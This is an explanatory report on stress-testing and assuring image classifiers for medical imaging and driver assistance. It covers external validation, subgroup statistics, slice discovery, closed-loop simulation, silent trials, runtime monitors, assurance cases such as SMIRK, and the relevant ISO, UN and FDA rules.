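| Less than 0.05 either way | 46.5% |
| Fall of 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Fall of 0.10 or more | 24.4% |

The 81% of algorithms that got worse include 28 that lost less than 0.05, so the figure makes the problem look more serious than it is. Outside test sets also tend to be smaller, which makes large changes more likely by chance. But chance should produce about as many rises as falls, and 42 algorithms fell by 0.05 or more while only four rose by that much. The typical drop is therefore real, though part of it may occur because developers publish whichever version did best on their own test.

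Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with the size of the drop, so a hospital can't tell from a published description whether a product will be among the quarter that lose the most. The review's summary card from the Radiological Society of North America also advises caution when a model does better on outside data, because some of those images may have leaked into development.

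Other reviews also found lower performance on external data. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) compared internal and external results for 77 studies and found an average drop of 6%, with a range from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2025) covered only six models, but all six did somewhat worse on external data, and specificity often fell the most. For example, a fracture classifier trained on younger patients had a sharp drop in specificity in an older group.

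Averages also hide how much one product's performance can vary. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* (Kumar, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025) cites a large study in which Aidoc's software found about 90% of acute neck fractures. A later evaluation in routine use put its sensitivity at about 55%. The two studies may have included different kinds of fracture, which could explain part of the gap. Even so, a hospital that had planned for the software to miss 10% of fractures would have seen it miss about 45%.

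### How many images are enough

A test without failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose a car approaches 300 different stop signs and recognises every one. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

If there are no failures in 300 approaches, the testers can claim a failure rate below about 1%. This limit is approximately $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of approaches, so claiming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 approaches without a failure. The claim covers only conditions like those in the test. If all 300 approaches were in dry weather, it doesn't cover rain.

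Subgroups are where the numbers usually run out. If a classifier finds 36 of the 40 pneumothoraces in patients without a chest drain, its sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could easily be lower. For a proportion $\hat{p}$ measured on $n$ cases, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from 77% to 96%. If the specification requires 85%, the test has not established that the classifier meets it. With 360 of 400 cases the interval would be 87% to 93%, and it would have.

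Published intervals are sometimes too narrow to be believable. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a classifier for detecting blocked kidneys in ultrasound images of infants. For girls, it reports a sensitivity of 100% with an interval from 100% to 100%. The girls' data included only six positive examples, so the Wilson interval is 61% to 100%. Resampling the data, a common way to calculate intervals, can't produce a miss if the original data contain none.

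**Repeated images.** All these formulas assume independent trials. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300 frames of a single stop sign in ten seconds. If the classifier reads the first frame correctly it will probably read the rest correctly too, so those frames are much closer to one trial than to 300. The same problem arises with patients. The last test set of Kwong and colleagues has 711 kidney observations, but they come from 202 patients, about 3.5 each. If there are $m$ images per patient and the results for one patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of images is

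$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With an assumed correlation of 0.5, the 711 observations carry about as much information as 315 independent ones. Testers can also account for the correlation by resampling whole patients or drives instead of single images.

A paired comparison, which runs two classifiers on the same images, is much more precise than running them on different ones. Suppose A gets 920 of 1,000 X-rays right and B gets 900. If these were separate sets of X-rays, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.5 to 4.5 points, so A might be no better. If they were the same X-rays, the testers could ignore every image on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong. Suppose that leaves 30, of which A gets 25 right and B gets 5. If the classifiers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 3,000 tests. The interval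 for the difference shrinks to between 0.9 and 3.1 points. Photographing the same patients with an old and a new camera likewise makes a comparison between the cameras more precise.

**Testing many subgroups.** If a team tests 40 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level and the classifier is equally good on all of them, the team should expect two false alarms on average. If the subgroups are independent, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%. Dividing the 5% by 40 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, but the stricter threshold also hides moderate weaknesses in small subgroups. A better compromise is to name a few high-hazard subgroups in advance and test those at the 5% level. The team can then treat any weaknesses found in the other subgroups as provisional until they are confirmed on new images.

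### Searching for weak subgroups automatically

A slice is a set of images with something in common. Slice discovery methods search for slices that nobody has listed and on which the classifier does badly. They extend the idea behind the clustering program that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried.

A well-known example is *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022). It uses a vision-language model, which converts an image and a fitting description into similar lists of numbers. Domino groups images that resemble each other and on which the classifier makes the same kind of error, then finds the phrase whose numbers are closest to those of each group. If a classifier mistakenly detects birds in empty skies, Domino would ideally output a group of such pictures with a description like "sky".

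To measure how often this works, the researchers set up 1,235 tests in which they knew which group was weak. In some, the group was rare in the training data. In others, its labels were unreliable, or the class was correlated with a second attribute, as pneumothorax is with chest tubes. The data included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the weak group in 36% of the tests, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two thirds of the weak groups, a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a classifier has no weak groups.

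False alarms are the opposite problem. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) explain how they arise in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that looks for clusters with many errors may return only the 10% that the classifier gets wrong. Someone looking at that cluster would see only misclassified pictures of zebras with people and conclude that the classifier always fails on such pictures.

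Plumb and colleagues define the false discovery rate as the share of reported groups that don't correspond to any true weakness. Calculating it requires a complete list of the classifier's weaknesses, which nobody has for a real product. They therefore used artificial pictures of squares, circles and other shapes, and created known weaknesses by mislabeling chosen groups of training images.

For a real classifier, the team has to check each reported group. It first writes down what the images have in common, then collects new images that fit the description without looking at the classifier's answers. Suppose a program returns 50 X-rays of patients with a curved spine, 30 of them misclassified. The team finds 200 more such X-rays, and the classifier gets 22 (11%) wrong, compared with 10% for all other patients. The apparent 60% error rate therefore came from how the program chose its examples.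 *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that most earlier studies in which people described the groups did not make this check.

Newer methods use different criteria for a good group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours groups that each contain a single kind of failure, even if that means splitting one broad weakness into several groups. These groups are easier to understand and fix, but each has fewer images and increases the number of tests. *GH-ESD* (2025) works on individual objects in an image, so it also covers pedestrians that a detector missed entirely. It scores how strongly each object fits a suspected cause and checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. Such a trend is harder to produce by picking out a handful of mistakes.

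*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared the subgroups these searches find with ordinary ones based on patient records. The task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays with unusually detailed annotations. The paper reports that the searches systematically exposed performance gaps in both artificial and real settings. This is a good reason to run such a search, but on real data nobody knows how many weak groups it missed.

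### When errors feed back into what the car sees

Most tests of driving networks use recorded images. The tester compares the network's output for each frame with the right answer, but the output doesn't affect the next frame. On the road, if a car steers slightly wrong, its camera records the next image from a slightly different position. A closed-loop test uses a simulator that moves the car according to the network's output and draws the next image from the new position.

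In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks that steer a car from camera images, both on recorded images and in closed loop. They generated 90 scenarios that cover every pair of settings for 32 features, such as the weather, the road type and the car's speed. A network passed the recorded-image test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

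| Network | Scenarios failed in closed loop (of 90) | Of these, also failed on recorded images | Scenarios on which the tests disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 41 (46%) |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 57 (63%) |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 54 (60%) |

Together, the recorded-image tests caught 74 of 224 closed-loop failures, about a third. In one scenario the steering error stayed below one degree in every frame, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Small errors can add up to this if they are in the same direction. A car whose heading is off by one degree drifts a metre sideways every 57 metres, which takes about seven seconds at 30 km/h. A good network would steer back, but the recorded images do not test this because they always show the road from the correct position.

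The two tests disagree partly because their pass marks differ. The recorded-image test uses an average over the whole drive, while the closed-loop test uses the car's furthest distance from the centre, so a car can fail the closed-loop test because of one bad bend that barely changes the average. A stricter limit on the average would catch more failures but would not remove the disagreement, because the two measures were only weakly related across scenarios (rank correlations below 0.5).

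A failure on recorded images was a more reliable sign. Of the 76 such failures, 74 also failed in the closed loop, and in the other two the road was too short for the car to drift far. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, since 83% of all the scenarios failed in the closed loop. Still, it supports testing networks on recorded images first and rejecting those that fail, without accepting any network just because it passes.

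Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which testing the network alone could replace testing the whole driving system in simulation. Over more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted with more than 71% accuracy whether the two tests would agree. The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, for example, the two tests nearly always disagreed for Autumn but agreed slightly more often than not for Chauffeur.

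These are small research networks that steer directly from the image, so their failure rates don't apply to cars on sale. Classification errors can also be harmless in a closed loop. If a car misses a stop sign at 80 metres but recognises it at 60, it can still stop comfortably, even though a test on recorded frames counts many errors. Testers need the closed loop to find out which classification errors affect how the car drives.

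### How well a simulator stands in for the road

A closed-loop result is useful only if the network behaves in the simulator as it would on a road. To check this, Ul Haq and colleagues generated 100 sunny drives in the simulator and matched 92 of them to stretches of real video with similar steering. They counted a pair as consistent if the network's average error on the simulated and real images differed by no more than 2.5 degrees. For Autumn, 96% of pairs were consistent, compared with 97% for Komanda and 66% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images in every inconsistent pair, perhaps because it had learned to rely too much on the texture of real photographs.

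The researchers conclude that simulated images are a reliable alternative to real ones, but their evidence does not fully support this. Autumn's average error on the real test video was about 0.9 degrees, yet two results could differ by nearly three times that and still count as consistent. This tolerance also equals the pass mark, so a network could pass on the real video, fail on the simulated one and still count as consistent. The real video was all sunny, so the comparison did not cover the rain, snow and fog in the main experiment's 90 scenarios.

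A project team can check its simulator by repeating some of the simulated scenarios on a test track. It should choose both passes and failures, and include the weather and lighting that matter most. A failure that occurs only in the simulator is a false alarm that wastes some effort, but a failure that occurs only on the track means the simulator is too easy and the team can no longer trust its other passes under those conditions. Even if 30 simulated passes all pass on the track as well, the $3/n$ rule only limits the share of misleading passes to about 10%, which is modest assurance for 30 expensive runs.

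### Running silently in a hospital

The medical counterpart to closed-loop simulation starts with a silent trial. The classifier processes patients' images as they arrive, but doctors never see its answers, so it can't harm anyone. Testers later compare its answers with the diagnoses.

Kwong and colleagues describe a trial of this kind that nearly ended work on their classifier. Swelling of a baby's kidney often resolves by itself but sometimes needs surgery, and the classifier was meant to tell the two cases apart from ultrasound images. On held-out images it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. In the silent trial, on 523 kidney observations from the same hospital, it flagged every observation and its AUC was 0.50.

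The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new images was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs, which store the pixels without JPEG's compression losses. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The team had also suspected differences between the patient groups, because the new patients were younger and the share of blocked kidneys on the right side had changed. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51.

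Doctors would not think about a change of file format, so the classifier's response to this nuisance change is over-sensitivity. The reported AUC interval of 0.50 to 0.50 suggests that the classifier also became under-sensitive, giving nearly all the images the same score whether or not the kidney was blocked. No test on the original files could have revealed the fault, but a stress test that re-saved the held-out images in another format would have taken minutes.

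Even after the repair, specificity at the chosen threshold was 26% to 32%, so about seven in ten healthy drainage systems would have triggered an alarm. Retraining on the old and new data together raised specificity to just over 50% in a second silent trial. The paper's table gives 48% for patients with swelling on the left side, although the text states that specificity exceeded 50% in every subgroup.

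Silent trials also expose mistakes in how researchers chose their original test patients. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running such trials, gives the example of exclusion criteria that nobody can apply at the time of prediction. A pneumothorax study might include only patients who had a CT scan within a day of their X-ray. When the X-ray arrives, no one knows who will have a CT, so the deployed classifier also processes X-rays from all the patients the study left out.

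The correct label can be uncertain here too. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as blocked if the patient eventually had surgery, so a flagged baby who needed surgery only after data collection ended would count as a false alarm. According to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, there is no formal guidance for silent trials, and researchers differ widely in what they call them and what they report. A buyer who hears that a product "passed a silent trial" should ask how many patients took part, what the threshold was and who decided the diagnoses. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* also recommends that developers document stress tests before live use, such as tests on images severely distorted by metal implants.

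### When the classifier is wrong and a doctor is reading

A silent trial can't show what doctors will do with the classifier's answers. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), which covers a different kind of medical software, recommends following the silent phase with studies of this bias and of how often clinicians override the system. For image classifiers, researchers can measure both in a reader study, in which doctors diagnose the same cases with and without the classifier's answers.

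The cases have to include some that the classifier gets wrong. Here is an invented example. Radiologists working alone find 85% of pneumothoraces. They find 95% when the classifier correctly flags the case, but only 70% when it wrongly answers "no pneumothorax". If the classifier's sensitivity is $s$, the radiologists using it find

$$0.95\,s + 0.70\,(1 - s)$$

of all cases. At a sensitivity of 90% this is 92.5%, a clear improvement on working alone. At 55%, it is about 84%, slightly worse than having no classifier. The break-even point is 60%. A subgroup in which the classifier does worse than that, perhaps patients without a drain, would be harmed by a product that helps patients on average.

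If half the classifier's answers in the study are wrong, the doctors will soon learn to ignore it, so errors should be about as common as they are in real use. The study then needs many cases to include enough errors. Each doctor should read the two versions of a case several weeks apart, in random order, so that remembering the case doesn't help. Doctors who know they are in a study and have no patients waiting are probably more careful than they would be on a busy night shift.

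Only a study during actual patient care can show whether patients benefit. The most convincing design assigns patients at random to care with or without the classifier. *DEPLOYR* suggests an easier option for systems that alert a doctor only when a patient's score exceeds a threshold. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert. This comparison estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold and provides little evidence about those with very high scores.

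Prospective clinical evidence for AI medical devices is rare. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis by Abulibdeh and colleagues of 1,357 AI medical devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three for clinical effectiveness.

### What a monitor can notice during use

A runtime monitor is a program that checks the classifier in use and raises an alarm or withholds an answer when something looks wrong. The simplest monitors check the input, such as the file format, the body part or the exposure. Others count the classifier's outputs. In the silent trial of the kidney classifier, a monitor that tracked the share of flagged patients would have caught the fault on the first day, without needing any diagnoses. In a car, a monitor can compare successive frames or different sensors, and react when an object's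 label changes from pedestrian to vehicle to bicycle within a few seconds.

Out-of-distribution detectors measure how far an image lies from the training images, usually using the network's internal values, and reject images that are too far away. They work well for obvious problems, such as a photograph of a foot sent to a chest classifier. But according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, they are less reliable at detecting subtle differences in how an image was taken, which can reduce the classifier's performance without triggering an alarm.

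Over-invariance is even harder for monitors to catch. If a classifier has learned to ignore the difference between two images, its internal activations may be almost the same for both, and a monitor that relies on those activations can't distinguish them either. Such a monitor would miss the noise images of Feather and colleagues, whose activations matched those of a photograph. Shortcuts cause a similar problem. An X-ray of a collapsed lung without a chest drain has nothing unusual for a monitor to detect, yet the classifier may miss the collapse with high confidence. A monitor that uses a separately trained network has a better chance, unless both networks learned the same shortcut from the same data.

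False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unsuitable, and a monitor catches 95% of these while wrongly rejecting 2% of good images. Out of 100,000 images, it correctly rejects 95 and wrongly rejects about 2,000. Staff who find that 19 out of 20 alarms are false will probably stop reacting to them. An alarm also has to come early enough to act on, which is a central question in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's degraded-vision detector.

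A hospital has to compare the classifier's answers with confirmed diagnoses to find the errors that automatic checks miss, and this is slow. With ten confirmed pneumothoraces a month, it takes four months to collect 40 cases. If the classifier found 36 of them, the hospital would still know only that the classifier's sensitivity was between 77% and 96%. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many recommendations for this kind of follow-up, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor their models or decide when to retire them.

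## Turning test results into an assurance case

A hospital may have a classifier's flip rate, its missed-change rate, and results from other hospitals and a silent trial, but none of these results is enough to decide whether doctors should use the classifier. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, connects the results to that decision through a structured argument that the classifier is acceptably safe for a stated use.

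### From results to a claim

The case starts with a claim and the context in which it holds. Its authors then split the claim into sub-claims that are small enough to test, attach the evidence for each, and state what they could not show. Here is an invented example for a pneumothorax classifier:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 3 of the classifier is acceptably safe for ordering a radiologist's queue |
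| Context | Adult frontal X-rays from the hospital's fixed machines; threshold of 0.4; a radiologist reads every X-ray the same day |
| Sub-claim on nuisance changes | A different scanner or exposure changes at most 3% of answers. Evidence: flip rates of 1% to 2% on altered images, and 2.4% on patients X-rayed on two machines |
| Sub-claim on relevant changes | The classifier misses fewer than 5% of changes in which air appears or disappears. Evidence: 3 missed changes in 200 pairs checked by radiologists |
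| Sub-claim on use | Urgent patients wait less, and no group of patients waits longer than before. Evidence: a trial on the wards |
| Gap | No images from portable machines, so the hospital does not run the classifier on them |

The evidence supports the sub-claim with 3 missed changes in 200 pairs, because the 95% confidence interval reaches only 4.3%. A fourth miss would extend the interval to just over 5%, and the evidence would no longer support the sub-claim.

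Reviewers should check each link by asking whether the evidence could be correct and the sub-claim still false. If all 200 pairs show large pockets of air, for example, the classifier might still miss most changes in small ones. The authors would then have to test small pockets or exclude them from the claim. Each gap in testing must also lead to action, because recording that portable machines are untested protects nobody unless someone stops the classifier from running on images from those machines.

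### AMLAS and a published case

The best-known method for building such a case around a trained network comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, combine reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence. The process has six stages:

1. **Scoping:** decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the network has to meet.
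2. **Requirements:** turn these into measurable requirements for the network.
3. **Data:** specify, collect and check the images for development and testing.
4. **Learning:** train the network and record the choices made.
5. **Verification:** test it on images that had no influence on training.
6. **Deployment:** test it inside the whole system.

Each stage ends with its own argument, and the six arguments together form the case for the network. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes that AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. Developers have to add a requirement about over-invariance deliberately, because they usually take robustness to mean stable answers and can follow the method without writing one.

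*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS case with its code and data. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly filter, rejects images that look unlike the training images. If the first network finds a pedestrian and the filter accepts the image, the car brakes.

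The operational design domain covers only a straight country road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Even so, the case needed the full set of 34 AMLAS documents, datasets, logs and arguments. The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else, and set numerical pass marks for both. The table shows the results on 208,884 verification images.

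| Requirement | Pass mark | Network alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

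The false-detection scenarios come closest to testing relevant changes. In some of them, the team replaced the pedestrian with a cube or a pyramid, for which the car should not brake. Without the filter, the network failed to reach its pass mark, partly because it misclassified pyramids as people. The filter rejected all of these shapes. However, a pyramid differs from a person in almost every respect, so the two are far from a minimal pair. An advertising board with a life-size photograph of a person would be a much harder test.

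### A failure in the published tables

The filter solved one problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues also published results for each type of pedestrian. Of the 2,762 extra misses, 2,546 were images of men, 203 of children and 13 of women.

The label "men" is misleading because the only man in the verification images was a construction worker. In an earlier test with a man in business-casual clothes, the filter rejected just 10 images, so the likely cause is the worker's clothing, which none of the three figures in the training images wore. Clothing is a nuisance change, so this is over-sensitivity.

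All three figures walked through the same scenarios, so about 30,700 of the images within 50 metres show the worker. The filter alone therefore made the system miss him in about 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit. Borg and colleagues applied their pass marks separately to children, whom they called the most troublesome group, and children passed with 0.81%. They did not apply them separately to the worker, and he does not appear in their log of erroneous behaviour, which covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the filter's poor results at close range.

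The system's design makes this worse, because once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it whatever later images show. One wrong rejection could therefore stop the car from braking for the worker at all. The tests of the complete system did not reveal this, but only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios featured the worker. SMIRK started to brake at the first opportunity in all 25, and hit the pedestrian in two because the pedestrian started too close.

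### The objection that authors select their evidence

Critics of assurance cases argue that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made this argument in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and recommended that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

A well-known example of a flawed safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had treated the case as paperwork. They left many hazards open or unclassified.

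Defenders of the method usually reply that independent reviewers can catch such bias, and SMIRK gives this some support. Before testing, reviewers from the partner organisations spent two weeks reading the requirements individually, then compared their findings. They added one requirement that the network recognise pedestrians of any size and another that it recognise them whatever their appearance. The case of the construction worker casts doubt on the second. Engineers from a company that had not helped train the network led the verification.

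But independence is a matter of degree. All the reviewers belonged to the project. Three people declared two of the final system tests passed, and one of them worked for the company that had led the training. The Nimrod case also had an independent adviser who, according to the review, failed to check it properly. A reviewer who reads only the finished argument is unlikely to notice a missing test, so reviewers need access to the raw results and the right to run their own tests.

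Another safeguard is to set the pass marks before testing. SMIRK's written requirements allow the system to miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results tables give the limit as 3%. With the filter, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. The discrepancy may be a simple slip, but a reader cannot tell. A dated, signed copy of the pass marks would show which limit was set before testing.

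A pass mark fixed in advance can still be arbitrary. Borg and colleagues took the 93% pass mark from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then confirmed that their system could reach it, rather than deriving it from the number of crashes people would accept.

The third reply is to record evidence against the claim as well as for it. For each sub-claim, the assurance case lists the results that would refute it, the attempts made to produce such results, and what those attempts found. SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour does part of this but omits what should have been its most serious entry. However, the team published its results in such detail that anyone can find the problem with the construction worker. Most commercial safety cases are confidential, so nobody outside the company and its assessors could make the same calculation.

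### Hazards without a fault

Car makers have traditionally followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A classifier that fails to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothes has not malfunctioned in this sense, because its hardware and code work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when the design itself isn't good enough. It calls the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstances that expose it a triggering condition. Low sun, for example, is a triggering condition for a camera that performs poorly in glare.

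Under the standard, a developer identifies possible hazards and the conditions that could trigger them, then decides how much risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer changes the design or restricts its use. The developer then tests the system to confirm that it handles the known hazardous scenarios, and runs further tests to look for unknown ones. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but not deliberate attacks.

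*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a component can look harmless under the older standard, ISO 26262. Its example is a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel when a network judges from the sensors that the road is suitable. The ISO 26262 analysis gave the function the lowest rating, which brings no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same function was hazardous because the network could wrongly accept a road and the driver could let go where the car needs steering, causing severe injuries.

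ISO 21448 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer, who can argue, for example, that the new system is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The developer then converts that level into test targets. Suppose a company accepts one missed stop sign per 1,000 miles, and its cars encounter 50 stop signs in that distance. The system may then miss at most 2% of signs. To show this with 95% confidence, the company must test the system on about 150 different signs without a miss.

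### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to machine learning. It states that AI is too varied and changes too fast for detailed requirements on the product or the process, so it focuses on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. It also covers datasets, evaluation of the finished argument, and retraining and renewed approval once cars are on the road.

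The worked case by Hawkins for BSI, the British standards body, shows what this means for a stop-sign detector. It lists, among others, these requirements from the standard:

- Every safety requirement for the network must trace back to a requirement, assumption or critical scenario, or to a possible cause of failure.
- Every test case must have criteria for passing and failing.
- Developers must report any part of the input range in which the network does not meet its requirements.
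- Verification must give confidence that the network has no unintended functions or properties.

The last point gives testers a reason to look for shortcuts, but the worked case does not look for them. All six features it varies, from rain to damage, are nuisance changes. It limits false detections where there is no stop sign, but no test replaces a stop sign with another sign in the same place.

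The case also shows how a test requirement can fail to capture the safety claim behind it. The safety analysis starts with an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, from which Hawkins derives the 95% requirement for video frames near a stop sign. If testers pool the frames of all signs, a detector that reads 95% of signs perfectly and misses the other 5% in every frame would pass, although it would exceed the 2% limit in the example above.

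The next step combines missed signs, false detections and position errors in one score, the mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. A detector could miss more signs and still reach this score by making fewer false detections. Hawkins acknowledges that the developers must justify how the score satisfies the original requirements, and a reviewer should insist on seeing that justification.

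Some of the evidence rests on assumptions a reviewer could test. The car is intended for British roads, but the images came from German roads and a different camera. The team removed signs that Britain does not use and judged the cameras comparable. It had too few pictures of heavy rain, so it added artificial ones.

### UL 4600, the UN rules and US law

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard, first published in 2020, for the safety cases of autonomous products. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's school-bus fixes, led the work on it. It is largely a list of topics that a safety case has to address, including ways that perception and machine learning can fail. This makes it somewhat harder to present evidence selectively, because anyone who leaves a topic out of a safety case has to explain why. The standard requires an independent assessment but sets no numerical pass marks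 for driving performance.

The United Nations has since adopted the same general approach. On 24 June 2026, its forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two versions. The first is a UN Regulation, which authorities use to approve vehicles. It is numbered 185 in the text that GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists as adopted. The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which countries can turn into their own law. In *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Bennett Jones expects Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

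Manufacturers must present a safety case, test their vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them in use. Alvarez reports in *UN adopts world's first global safety rules for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) that manufacturers' safety management systems also need an independent audit. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft approved in January set no single performance figure that every system must reach. A classifier's flip rate therefore matters only if the manufacturer or the authority makes it part of the safety case.

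The start date needs checking. Autonomous Vehicle International reported in the summer that the regulation would take effect in about a month, but earlier UN regulations took longer. The one on automated lane keeping, for example, was adopted in June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021.

US federal law has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards through investigations and recalls. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme, AV STEP, in which independent assessors would examine a company's safety case. Neither this proposal nor the UN's global text by itself requires a US manufacturer to write a safety case.

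US rules, though, are more specific than any of these frameworks for one function, automatic emergency braking. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024 with a compliance date of September 2029, requires it in new cars. The car must avoid hitting a pedestrian dummy at set speeds, in daylight and in the dark. It must also not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when passing between two parked cars. These tests include a nuisance change in lighting and a simple check for needless braking, but they cover few of the situations on a real road.

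### Medical devices in the United States

FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, issued on 7 January 2025, describes what a manufacturer should submit before selling an AI-enabled device. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.

For performance validation, the draft recommends testing on data not used in development and reporting results for the whole intended population and for relevant subgroups. The aim is to show whether patients benefit similarly across groups such as age, sex and race. Breaking results down by age and sex would not have revealed the problem with chest drains, so a manufacturer also has to consider subgroups defined by treatment, severity and equipment.

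The draft also covers repeatability and reproducibility. A device is repeatable if it gives the same result when the same patient is imaged again under the same conditions, and reproducible if the result stays the same when the operator, machine or site changes. Both test the effect of nuisance changes on real images, and the skin-lesion model that Young and colleagues tested on repeat photographs would have done badly. The draft has no matching test in which a finding appears or disappears while the rest of the image stays the same. Manufacturers report sensitivity and specificity, but they usually measure them on different patients, and a model can score higher on both by relying on a shortcut.

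The guidance was probably still a draft in mid-2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, which covers the year ending 30 September 2026, includes the final version in its lower-priority B-list. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) discusses final FDA guidance on other topics but mentions no final version of this one.

According to the Congressional Research Service, FDA has authorised roughly 1,450 AI devices, most of them through a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to a device already on sale. A new classifier can therefore reach the market with tests as weak as those used for an older one, unless FDA asks for more.

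### Retrained models

An assurance case for version 3 of a classifier does not cover version 4, which needs its own stress tests. The FDA normally expects a new submission for significant changes, which would make frequent retraining slow and expensive. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to approve manufacturers' planned changes in advance.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The second part covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself. FDA issued an updated version in August 2025, which is the date the Congressional Research Service gives for the final guidance.

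Such a plan sets pass marks in advance, one of the safeguards against selective evidence. It protects against invariance failures only if some of those pass marks are for invariance tests. If the plan for the pneumothorax classifier requires only 90% sensitivity, the manufacturer could release a version that relies more on chest drains than the last one did.

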